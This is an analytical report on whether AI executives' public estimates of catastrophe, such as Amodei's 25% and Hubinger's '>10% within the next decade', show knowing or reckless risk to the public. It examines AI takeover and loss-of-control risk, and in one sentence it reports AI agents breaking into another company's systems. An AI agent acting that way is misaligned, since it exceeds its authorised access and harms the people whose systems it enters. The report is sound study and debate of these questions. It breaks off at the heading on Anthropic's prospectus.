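# AI Leaders' Estimates of Catastrophe: Do They Show Knowing or Reckless Risk to the Public?

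## The question and the terms it turns on

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is one of a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. In September 2025, at a conference held in Washington by the news outlet Axios, an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Amodei said he hated the term. He then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025), and Anthropic continued to build AI models afterward.

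Other heads of frontier developers, and some of their senior researchers, have also given sizeable estimates, and in 2023 many of them signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Some people take such statements as a confession that the speakers are building a product they think may ruin the world. Others take them as a sales pitch, or as honest guesses from people trying to steer a dangerous technology that would arrive with or without them. The dispute is over what the statements prove, especially whether they show that the speakers are knowingly or recklessly putting the public at risk.

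That dispute was mostly confined to specialists until the autumn of 2026. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and a senior colleague backed him. The row over extinction estimates that followed reached "lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anthropic had by then submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus (Form S-1), which a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. A prospectus has a section on risks, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how lawyers would word Anthropic's. A lawsuit that followed in November quotes the leaders' own words.

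### From a remark to an accusation

To get from "I think there is a 25% chance" to "you are wronging the rest of us", a critic needs four claims:

1. The speaker believes the number.
2. The number concerns the speaker's own work, and not just AI in general.
3. The risk falls on people who have not agreed to it.
4. Nothing justifies it.

The accusation needs all four. People who dismiss the warnings of catastrophe as hype deny that the leaders believe their own estimates. People who think the leaders are sincere but justified accept that they believe them, and argue either that the company's own work adds no danger or that the benefits are worth the risk. These two defences are hard to combine, because a leader whose warnings are only advertising cannot also claim that he built carefully out of real fear.

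There are decent reasons to doubt the belief. Amodei gave his figure on stage, answering a question whose central term he disliked. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field who has given his own estimate, says that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, thinks the main use of a "probability of doom" is as marketing, because when a respected person states a number forcefully, others stop to consider why. His view is milder than what this report calls the marketing reading, which holds that talk of catastrophe serves to advertise AI's power or to shape regulation and does not report belief at all.

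But a rough number can be sincere, because a person's credence (their degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1) can be vague and still be real. Axios notes that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Someone who cannot say whether the chance is 5% or 40% still thinks there is a serious chance. For the accusation, the exact figure therefore matters less than whether the speaker really believes the danger is well above zero, and one remark at a conference is weak evidence either way.

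It is also unclear how much of Amodei's 25% concerns Anthropic. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". If the passage is inevitable, his figure resembles a forecast of something he doesn't control, and Anthropic could be adding a lot to the danger, adding nothing or even reducing it. Nielsen writes that he grew frustrated at hearing people at AI companies use "probability of doom" fatalistically, as though their own choices could not change the outcome. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei himself described models of the kind Anthropic makes as "very unpredictable" and said that controlling them is very difficult, which makes it hard to treat the danger as unrelated to what his company does.

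The claim that the public has not agreed to the risk is the hardest of the four to deny, at least where the harm is extinction. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is, if anything, generous to the AI companies, because a passenger can refuse to board, while nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe, including people who have never used a chatbot. Governments have let the companies carry on, and a defender might say the public agrees through them, but this seems to me weak consent, if tolerance counts as consent at all. In Pew Research surveys that Axios cites, about half of Americans said in 2023, 2024 and 2025 that AI made them more concerned than excited, though being worried is not the same as refusing. The claim weakens a good deal if "really,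 really badly" means a smaller harm that falls mainly on customers or investors who accepted it.

A risk can be justified even when the people exposed to it have not agreed to it. Few people object when an ambulance speeds through traffic, although it endangers pedestrians who had no say. Amodei's justification, given at the Council on Foreign Relations, is that if the technology was going to matter this much, "we really needed to do a good job of building it". Whether that reason is good enough depends on the size of the risk, who gains, and what would happen if the company stopped. A p(doom) estimate gives at best the size of the risk, and often does not give even that.

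### What a p(doom) leaves open

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that people worried about AI should drop the term, in part because two people who use it may mean different things by it. Estimates can differ in the event they cover, the period in which it has to happen, and the conditions they assume.

The most obvious problem is defining the event. "Doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios points out. Amodei's phrase was vaguer still, and reporters supplied their own meanings. TechRadar, in *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, took it to cover threats to societal systems, existential risks, misuse and runaway outcomes. Windows Central put the same remark under a headline about job losses, then discussed a 25% chance of AI "dooming us all". Critics who quote the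 25% as an estimate of extinction are adding a claim that Amodei did not make.

The confusion can also make someone's view seem less grim than it is. In a comment under King's essay, a reader imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who both think it very likely that humanity will lose power to AI systems and unlikely that those systems will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of power as doom and puts its probability at 90%, while Bob counts only death and says 5%, adding that building AI is worth the risk. Alice takes the 5% to mean that Bob sees little danger. In fact, he puts the chance that humanity loses power at 95% and has accepted that as a consequence of building AI.

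The time periods vary just as widely. King contrasts death from AI within 5 to 10 years with death within 80 to 200 years. If we assume for simplicity that the risk is the same every year, a 25% chance over ten years is about 2.8% a year, while a 25% chance over a century is about 0.3% a year. Amodei's answer, as Axios reported it, included no time period.

Conditions take more explaining, because they change the arithmetic. King distinguishes the chance of catastrophe given AGI (artificial general intelligence, which matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks) from the chance given superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all of them. Neither is an overall forecast. Suppose the head of a company thinks there is a 25% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence, and a 60% chance that somebody builds it. The chance of catastrophe by that route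 is

0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, or 15%.

Her overall figure also has to include the chance that nobody builds superintelligence but something else goes wrong, such as terrorists using a weaker system to plan an engineered pandemic. If she puts the chance of catastrophe without superintelligence at 2%, this adds 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8 percentage points, for a total of 15.8%. So she could honestly give her p(doom) as either 25% or about 16%.

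People with different beliefs can also give the same estimate, and this matters more for judging conduct. One person may think superintelligence is only 20% likely but put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if it arrives. Another may think it is 75% likely, with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Both estimate a 15% chance of catastrophe overall. If both work on building superintelligence, only the first is trying to build something that he expects to end in catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, suggests asking about better-defined events whose sequence could lead to catastrophe, instead of guessing at the end result.

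Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wants estimates of doom to depend on what people do. He calls this "action-conditional doom" in a thread reprinted in the post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. The post then distinguishes the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques from the chance of doom all things considered. A commenter objects that developers will use whatever techniques exist by then, so the "present techniques" figure may be far too high, and that listeners will mistake it for a forecast. That is a fair worry about public debate, but judging one company's responsibility still requires conditional estimates, because it means comparing the risk if the company carries on with the risk if it stops.

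Suppose the head of the company again puts the chance that somebody builds superintelligence at 60% and the chance of catastrophe if they do at 25%, for an overall risk of 15%. If she closed the company, rivals would carry on, and the chance that somebody builds superintelligence would fall only to 57%. The risk would then be 14.25%, so her work adds 0.75 percentage points. But suppose she also believes that her company's safety research makes the whole industry more careful, and that without it the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence would be 27%. Closing the company would then raise the risk to about 15.4% (0.27 × 0.57), so by her own estimates she makes the world slightly safer by keeping it open.

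This example illustrates the replacement defence, which holds that others would build the technology anyway, and less safely, so one's own work adds no risk or reduces it. I invented the numbers, and small changes to them reverse the result. If closing the company cut the chance of superintelligence to 50%, the risk after quitting would be 13.5%, making it much safer than staying. The defence depends on how much quitting would change both the likelihood of superintelligence and its danger, and an estimate of "25%" alone doesn't show either.

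### Knowing, reckless and negligent

People use "knowingly" and "recklessly" more loosely in conversation than in careful argument. An everyday example helps define them. A roofer is stripping old tiles and throwing them into the street.

Suppose a man on a roof throws a tile onto a pavement full of market shoppers. He has nothing against them, but he can see that the tile is practically certain to hit somebody. He injures that person knowingly. Knowledge, as a mental state, is awareness that a result is practically certain to follow from one's act, whether or not one wants that result.

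Now suppose the street is quiet. The roofer knows that someone walks past every few minutes, but he throws the tiles without looking because it saves him a trip down the ladder. He is reckless, which means that he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk. If it never occurs to him that there is a footpath behind the hedge, though any careful roofer would have checked, he is negligent, which means that he fails to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not he notices the risk. If he ropes off the path and posts a lookout, and a tile still hits someone after a freak bounce, he may have done nothing wrong, even though he knew the chance of an accident was not zero.

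The roofer on the quiet street knows that he is exposing passers-by to a chance of injury, so we could fairly say that he "knowingly put people in danger". But he does not know that anyone will be hurt. Knowing that one imposes a risk and knowing that harm will follow are different states of mind, and they are easy to confuse because "knowingly" can describe both. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law in the United States, makes the same distinction. Under the Code, a person knows that a result will follow only if he is aware that it is "practically certain".

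Even on the harshest reading, in which he meant every word, meant extinction and meant his own company's models, Amodei's remark does not show that he knows catastrophe will follow. He gave catastrophe a 25% chance, which is far from the practical certainty that knowledge requires. The remark could show that he is aware of a very large risk. Awareness is necessary for recklessness, but the critic must still show that the risk comes from his conduct, that he disregards it and that it is unjustified. If he sincerely believes that his company lowers the total risk, he does not believe he is imposing one, though he could be culpably wrong.

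Repeating a risky act can turn awareness of a risk into knowledge of a result. If a roofer throws a thousand tiles, each with a 1% chance of hitting someone, he can be practically certain that somebody will be hit, without knowing who. A company whose product reaches hundreds of millions of people may be just as certain that it will cause some smaller harms. Extinction can happen only once, so there are no repeated cases to add up, and an estimate of its probability would have to be close to 100% to amount to knowledge of the result.

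All of this concerns the speaker's state of mind, and the speaker may be wrong about the world. His estimate is therefore direct evidence of his attitude but much weaker evidence of the danger itself. If the street was empty all along, the careless roofer endangered nobody. Similarly, suppose the sceptics are right and AI poses no real danger of catastrophe. A leader who sincerely believed in a 25% chance and pressed on without good reason would still have shown a troubling willingness to risk other people's lives, but he would not in fact have exposed them to that risk.

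## What AI leaders and researchers have said in public

An estimate of catastrophe is mainly evidence of what the speaker thinks, so the speaker's exact words matter. These can be hard to establish, because many of the well-known quotations reach readers through collections that campaigners have compiled. ControlAI, a campaign group, keeps a long page of dated quotations from AI leaders. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares have a similar page, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it often includes the question the speaker was answering. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, has sorted such remarks by company.

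The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site quotes Hinton's 2024 statement that the existential risk is more than 50%, but leaves out the rest of his sentence, which ControlAI prints: "but I don't say that because there's other people think it's less". The missing words change the meaning, because he seems to have been separating his own hunch from the figure he would defend after allowing for the disagreement of people he respects. In August 2026 he gave CNN a figure of 10% to 20%, according to Axios. In September he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reported. Hinton may not have changed his mind between 2024 and 2026, even though the later figures are lower.

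The remarks of 2026 are easier to trace. Some of the most important were posts on X that news outlets quoted at length, as in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Others come from press accounts of interviews and lectures, such as Basir's *Can AI cause human extinction?* (2026) and Wilkins' *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026). The table below lists the main statements by date. In the column on the speaker's own work, "Unclear" means the speaker talked about AI in general.

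| Speaker and role at the time | Date | Words or number | Event | Period | Condition | Own company's work? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of human-level AI | Human-level AI exists | Unclear | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Sam Altman, head of Y Combinator | Feb 2015 | "probably the greatest threat" | End of humanity | None | Somebody develops superhuman machine intelligence | No, OpenAI did not exist yet | ControlAI |
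| Sam Altman, same role | June 2015 | "probably, most likely" | "the end of the world" | None | None | No, OpenAI did not exist yet | ControlAI, which dates it to July |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Jan 2023 | "lights out for all of us" | Apparently everyone's death | None | "The bad case" | Unclear | ControlAI |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Oct 2023 | 10% to 25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None | None | Unclear | ControlAI |
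| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | Oct 2023 | As serious as climate change; no number | "the risks of AI" | None | None | Unclear | ControlAI |
| Yoshua Bengio, academic | 2023 | "around, like, 20 percent" | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | None | No, he did not run an AI company | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | 2024 | Worries more about "an untrustworthy actor"; no number | Misuse of very strong AI | None | Such an actor has the strongest AI | No, he meant other people's AI | Future of Life Institute |
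| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | June 2024 | "more than 50%" | "the existential threat" | None | None | No, he had left Google | ControlAI |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Mar 2025 | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | Killer robots annihilate humanity | 5 to 10 years | None | Unclear | ControlAI |
| Dario Amodei, same role | Sept 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | Unclear | Axios |
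| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Oct 2025 | "Yes" | Superintelligence is still the greatest threat to humanity's existence | None | None | Unclear | ControlAI |
| Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind | Aug 2026 | "not zero"; numbers are "just guessing" | Human extinction | None | None | Unclear | Basir |
| Jacob Coxon, researcher resigning from Anthropic | Sept 2026 | "could kill us all"; no number | Everyone's death | By the end of the decade | None | Yes, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic | Axios |
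| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Sept 2026 | ">10%" | AI kills all humans | The next decade | None | Partly, he said Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board member | Nov 2026 | "maybe 20 percent" | People are "dead or enslaved", or suffer collateral damage | One year | None | Unclear | Wilkins |
| Paul Christiano, same role | Nov 2026 | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | None | Developers build AI as fast as they can | Unclear | Wilkins |

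Legg is the only person in the table who specifies an event, a period and a condition, and his range is 5% to 50%. He also said that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. In January 2025, according to ControlAI, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within three years. It would be wrong to combine this figure with his earlier range and quote the result as his forecast, because the two remarks are almost fourteen years apart and he may have changed his mind about the danger. Multiplying them would give a chance of between 2.5% (0.5 × 0.05) and 25% (0.5 × 0.5) that AGI arrives within those three years and humans die out within a year of its arrival.

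### Altman's joke, if it was one

In February 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, Altman (2015) wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that the development of superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He ranked it first because he thought other threats, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human. The ranking implies very little about how likely the threat is, and somebody could agree with all of this and still think the chance of extinction was 2%. The regulation he went on to propose, which appears on the *Technology predictions* page of his blog, would have covered both people who misuse such a system and the "accident" case, in which somebody develops one and it acts unpredictably.

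About four months later, Altman made the remark that critics quote most often, while Mike Curtis, a vice president of engineering at Airbnb, was interviewing him on stage at the company's Open Air conference. Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (2015) described Altman as "on fire" that day, with opinions on subjects from the end of the world to coal and nuclear plants. Discussing the growing market for AI, he said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and then that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

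There are several versions of Altman's remark about AI and the end of the world. ControlAI quotes a longer one, in which the great companies are "created with serious machine learning", and dates it to July. If it is the same remark, that date must be wrong, because *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) quoted it on 6 June. The Future of Life Institute quotes Altman as saying that AI will "sort of lead to the end of the world". The "sort of" matters more than the date, because people don't usually use it in a forecast they mean literally.

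The line is also structured like a joke, moving from the end of the world to investment advice, and Altman was speaking as a start-up investor about a market. But he seems to have been serious about the subject. Galef reports that in the same interview he said that if he were President Obama he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research.

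If Altman meant the line literally, it is about the most damaging thing any AI leader has said. "Most likely" means a chance above 50%, and later that year he helped to found OpenAI. The second half, about great companies, would be worse for him than the first, because it sounds as if he saw an enormous risk and accepted it for the sake of business, which is close to the definition of recklessness. If he was joking, the remark contains no probability estimate, and the second half shows only his sense of humour. The joke wouldn't show that he was unworried either, since people joke about things that frighten them. Even without the quip, a critic can cite the blog post, which Altman wrote at leisure and published under his own name. It shows that he took the danger seriously before OpenAI existed, but it gives no probability and does not make light of the danger.

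### One sentence and hundreds of signatures

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a signed one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then a professor at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. A longer letter published shortly before had called for a pause in AI experiments, and people who shared the concerns behind it could still object to the pause. In a text accompanying the statement, the Center said that experts still found it difficult to speak up about extreme risks and that it hoped to make this easier.

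More than 350 scientists, researchers and executives signed the statement, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'*. They included Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the heads of three frontier developers, and the researchers Hinton and Bengio. The Future of Life Institute lists other signatories by company: Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and two more of its co-founders; an OpenAI co-founder and an OpenAI board member; Legg and Ibrahim at Google DeepMind; and two co-founders of xAI. Musk is not on the institute's list for xAI, although he has talked about annihilation more bluntly than most signatories. The institute lists nobody from Meta, whose research chief at the time, Yann LeCun, did not sign.

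Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the statement "without precedent" and asked when tech entrepreneurs had ever told the public that their own technology could wipe out the human race. But signing it commits a person to little, because it gives no probability or date and mentions no company. People with very different estimates signed it. They include everyone quoted on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, among them Legg, who gave "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%.

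People with far lower estimates could sign just as honestly. A one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people alive amounts to 8 million deaths on average, which is plenty to justify a global priority. A signatory could also believe that the danger comes from terrorists or a careless rival, and that her own employer's work reduces it. And "mitigating" a risk is different from ending the activity that causes it, so a signatory who kept building AI did not break any promise in the sentence.

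Still, nobody could sign the sentence while believing that the risk is imaginary or too small to deserve attention. The head of a frontier developer who signed also knew what his company was making. Readers can easily infer that he included his own AI in the risk, but the sentence refers only to "AI". In 2026 Krueger, who had suggested the sentence, told the Los Angeles Times for *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* that "we need to stop AI now". The month before, Ibrahim, an executive of a company that builds AI, had stood by the same sentence. Basir quotes her as saying that it would be irresponsible to stop talking about existential risks.

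Google DeepMind had already been more explicit in April 2025, when it published a long technical paper on AGI safety, with Legg among the authors. The paper gives existential risks that could "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of severe harm. It discusses how to prevent such harms but does not estimate how likely they are. It is better evidence that the company knew of the danger than an answer on a conference stage, because researchers wrote it with care and the company published it as its own work. It is also unusual, since the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind's corporate communications rarely mention extreme risks, although its leaders regularly discuss them in interviews.

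### What has changed since 2023

Elon Musk has given similar odds for different events. At a summit in Saudi Arabia in 2024, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, according to the Future of Life Institute. In February 2025 he spoke of "only 20% chance of annihilation", and a month later he told Senator Ted Cruz there was a 10% to 20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity within 5 to 10 years. AI could go bad in many ways that leave most people alive, so annihilation ought to be less likely than AI going bad. His similar figures for both suggest that he was repeating a stock answer more than calculating the odds.

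In July 2025, after his company released the model Grok 4, Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", Axios reported. The remark shows a willingness to accept the risk as well as awareness of it. It is the closest any leader has come in public to describing his own disregard for the risk, but Musk makes many public remarks, and one offhand comment is weak evidence of how he runs a company.

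It is unclear whether Amodei's estimate of the risk has risen, because he described the bad outcome differently each time he gave a figure. In July 2023 he told an interviewer from Fortune (2023) that his guess was that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. He said 10% to 25% in October 2023 and 25% in September 2025, which was already the top of his October 2023 range. It is also unclear exactly what Axios asked him in 2025. Its article explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but according to its post on X, which TechRadar reprinted, the interviewer asked whether AI "ends in disaster".

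In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", which makes it a little odd that his estimate had barely changed. He may believe that people have become better at handling the danger as it has come nearer. Or he may have picked a figure in 2023 that felt about right and repeated it since. In that case the 25% is a poor guide to his view, though he clearly thinks the danger is serious.

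Altman's tone has changed more than anyone's. In January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". In June 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", and the Future of Life Institute concluded that he appeared to have tempered his warnings. But in October 2025, when asked whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to humanity's existence, he answered "Yes". In September 2026 he told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". These remarks are consistent, since a person can expect the arrival of superintelligence to be manageable and still consider it the greatest threat. It is therefore risky to infer from his shifts in tone that his beliefs have changed.

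Paul Christiano formerly led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2023 he estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the development of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He estimated a 46% chance that humanity would by then have irreversibly messed up its future in some way. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he announced he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce the risks, and wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

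In a lecture that Wilkins reported in November, Christiano again gave "maybe 20 percent", but now for a single year and without assuming that anyone builds such powerful AI. The estimate also covered a broader event, which included people being enslaved or suffering collateral damage. Even so, he had become much more worried than the matching numbers suggest. Wilkins thinks that Christiano undermines his warning by sitting on OpenAI's board. That objection would be stronger if Christiano had formed his view after years of building the company's models, but he was already saying that the danger was close when he joined, and he gave it as his reason for joining.

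### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that this was not a marketing stunt. According to Coxon, executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but he had heard the same people express fear in private.

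Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Coxon's post differed because it was mainly about what other people believe. If he is right, the leaders' public remarks understate their fear rather than exaggerate it.

He was in a position to know something about it, and he gave up shares in Anthropic to say it. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before they would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns equity in OpenAI, though. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he named none of the executives whose private fears he described.

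Parts of his account weigh against the broadest reading of it. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, so they probably do not earnestly believe that their work might kill everyone. He thought that staff at Anthropic understood the stakes well and carried on because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would cut corners later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

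By the next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that "Jacob is correct here" and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence and that the company was not clearly on course to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than people, added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. In general, he wrote, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

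Readers soon blurred the timeline Hubinger had given. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, took him to mean that AI had a more than 10% chance of destroying us by 2030, and the Los Angeles Times summed up the warning as one about "this decade". Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which was little more than four years away, while Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger probably doesn't think it is constant, because he later explained that today's models pose little danger. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*, he is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, and says it is "happening faster than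 we thought".

Shendruk objects that no data support a figure like this, yet it sounds scientific and lends authority to what would otherwise be a wild claim. That is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement of the danger, though a rough guess can still be sincere. Hubinger labelled the number a personal opinion, so it shouldn't be read as Anthropic's forecast either. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that the company had not officially assigned any such probability.

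The only part of Coxon's post that Hubinger explicitly confirmed was the sincerity of the fear, though his reply is sometimes described as a confession on Anthropic's behalf. He did not repeat the charge that the company was acting irresponsibly, and the claim that it was trying its best counts against that charge. Even so, his post comes closer than any other remark in the table to what a critic needs. It includes a number, a definite event and a period, and it connects the danger to Anthropic, since the man whose job is to make the company's future models safe admits that there is no plan yet for the most dangerous ones. But it does not show whether Anthropic's work raises or lowers the risk.

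### Leaders and researchers who disagree

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, reached the opposite conclusion. In October 2024, while still at Meta, he called worries about an existential threat "complete B.S.", according to the Future of Life Institute. He argued that researchers would need at least "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat" before anyone worried about superintelligence.

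One objection to this argument is that the problem may take longer to solve than the advance warning allows. Bengio has made a similar point by comparing AI with climate change, which gave the world decades to respond. Another objection is that the comparison with a cat is out of date. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and is sceptical about extinction, describes current models as superhuman at mathematics and software engineering, though still badly limited in intuition and creativity.

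By 2026 LeCun had founded his own company, AMI Labs, and he stated his position a little more mildly. Axios reported that he called any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess but said doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". How reassuring that is depends on how likely one thinks nuclear war is.

Meta's other leaders held similar views. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, compared the discussion of existential risk to a moral panic. Zuckerberg called deception by AI systems one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said that Meta focused more on risks it could see today. But he thought that people who worried about AI-assisted bioweapons had a point, and he worried deeply about a hostile government or an untrustworthy company having the strongest AI.

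Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he considers attacks on infrastructure or with biological agents well worth debating. His main argument is that people who fear recursive self-improvement underrate how much of the work, such as deciding how to divide up resources inside a company, still depends on humans. He thinks AI will speed up the research it is good at but run into its limits elsewhere, so he expects much smaller gains than the alarmed researchers do. A reader replied that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, that summer without any recursive self-improvement, which suggests that people can lose control of AI sooner than Lambert allows. That seems right about loss of control, though a break-in falls far short of human extinction.

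Lambert is also a useful source on whether the warnings are sincere, because he has no wish to defend them. He thinks Coxon acted in good faith and that a substantial group of staff at the frontier developers, though perhaps not a majority, share Coxon's views. He also thinks many of them are out of touch, especially at Anthropic, where he says people work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. If he is right, their estimates are weaker evidence of the actual risk, but he gives no reason to think they are lying.

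Some sceptics about extinction are just as angry with the companies. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that systems based on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer and repeats the process. He argues that most agents are fairly harmless, and that the dangerous ones are those that developers equip with hacking tools, strip of safety checks and leave to run unsupervised for days. He thinks the companies could give these up with almost no loss of revenue. Newport rejects the companies' account of the danger but still accuses them of recklessness. His accusation doesn't depend on any estimate of p(doom), because he thinks unrestricted agents will inevitably cause harm on a smaller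 scale.

The Los Angeles Times described optimists who reply more generally that most predicted disasters, such as the Y2K computer bug, didn't happen because people noticed the problem and fixed it. This is a fair point against fatalism, but it offers little support for ignoring the warnings, since programmers fixed the bug after other people had warned about it.

LeCun and Zuckerberg spent years building large AI models while playing down the risk of extinction. Altman and Amodei could have done the same, and that position would have been easier to explain to customers. Their choice not to is some evidence that they meant what they said, although they would also have had reason to voice alarm if it was good for business.

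### Notice of the danger

The public remarks most firmly establish that the leaders had notice of the danger, meaning information that would alert a person to it. Legg answered the question about extinction in 2011, soon after he co-founded DeepMind. Musk guessed in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and he and Altman helped to found OpenAI the following year. In 2017, before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei said he could see no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity. None of these men can plausibly say that the possibility had never occurred to him, even if Altman was joking at the Airbnb conference.

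Having notice of a risk is much weaker than believing in it. Zuckerberg and LeCun had heard the same warnings, so they also had notice, but a critic would struggle to show from their public remarks that either believed extinction was a serious possibility. A leader who speaks frankly about the risk therefore gives critics more evidence to use against him than one who dismisses it, even if the frank leader is more careful at work. It is harder to tell how strongly any of them believes in the risk. Ibrahim calls every number a guess, and Hinton endorses two different numbers at once, while Coxon and Marks report that the fear is greater in private and among people near the top. If Coxon and Marks are right, the published figures may understate what the leaders think.

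The remarks give the least evidence about whose conduct creates the risk. In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic, because all of humanity would unite to lower p(doom) if it were high. He describes a danger from AI in general that everybody would help to reduce, and he hardly mentions Google. Most of the leaders in the table talk in much the same way. Hubinger is an exception, because he means the people at Anthropic when he says that "we" do not yet have a plan.

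## Warnings to investors, legislators and courts

An executive faces little penalty for being wrong in an interview, but investors can sue a company whose prospectus misleads them, and a witness who knowingly lies to Congress under oath commits a crime. Formal statements are therefore better evidence of some things than interviews or conference remarks are, but the penalties also push people towards particular wordings, which can make it harder to tell how worried they are.

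### Anthropic's prospectus

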